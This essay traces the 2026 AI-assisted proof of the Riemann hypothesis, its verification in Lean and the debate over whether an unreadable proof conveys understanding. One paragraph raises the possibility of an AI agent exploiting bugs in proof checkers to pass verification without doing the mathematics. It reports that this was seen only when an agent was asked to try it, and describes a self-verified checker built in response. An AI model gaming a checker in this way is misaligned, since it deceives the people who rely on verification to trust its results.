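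In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's large language model, to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* corrected some excited readers by saying that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The correction was sensible, because a proof must cover every nontrivial zero.

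By October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Human experts were able to work through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, just over three months after the failed attempt, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

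The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody could read it all, so the community checked it by machine. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

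1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several separate proof checkers accept the underlying proof.

The first and third checks address the weakness that Yates pointed out. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes further tests of all 175,187 modules, including one that confirmed the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and no extra assumptions.

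The fourth check matters because the checkers are software too. AI models became good at finding bugs in them during 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has seen this only when someone asked an agent to try it. In response to the bugs, he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. An error that all of these programs would miss is very hard to imagine.

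These results have made several earlier judgements out of date. The August 2025 headline about a slowdown now looks clearly wrong, at least for mathematics. Humans are no longer comfortably in the lead, even on research problems. Quanta Magazine was right early in 2026 that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough", but that had stopped being true by September. The title of Wilkins's March episode could have passed for podcast hype, but it has held up better than any of those judgements.

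The worry about understanding has grown, however. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so 17 million unreadable lines don't count as one.

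That is a reasonable account of why mathematicians value proofs, but "empty" is too strong. Number theorists have written many papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold without the assumption. Experts also made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof, so an AI proof need not stay opaque, although this one is far longer than anything people are used to reading.

Tao had already suggested an alternative to racing to be first. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, he said the field should put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. There is now plenty of that work. In October OpenAI released findings on 377 more problems, according to an article listed with Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine*. But people may not keep the work to themselves for long,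 because language models can also try to explain proofs, and Lean can't check whether an explanation is any good.
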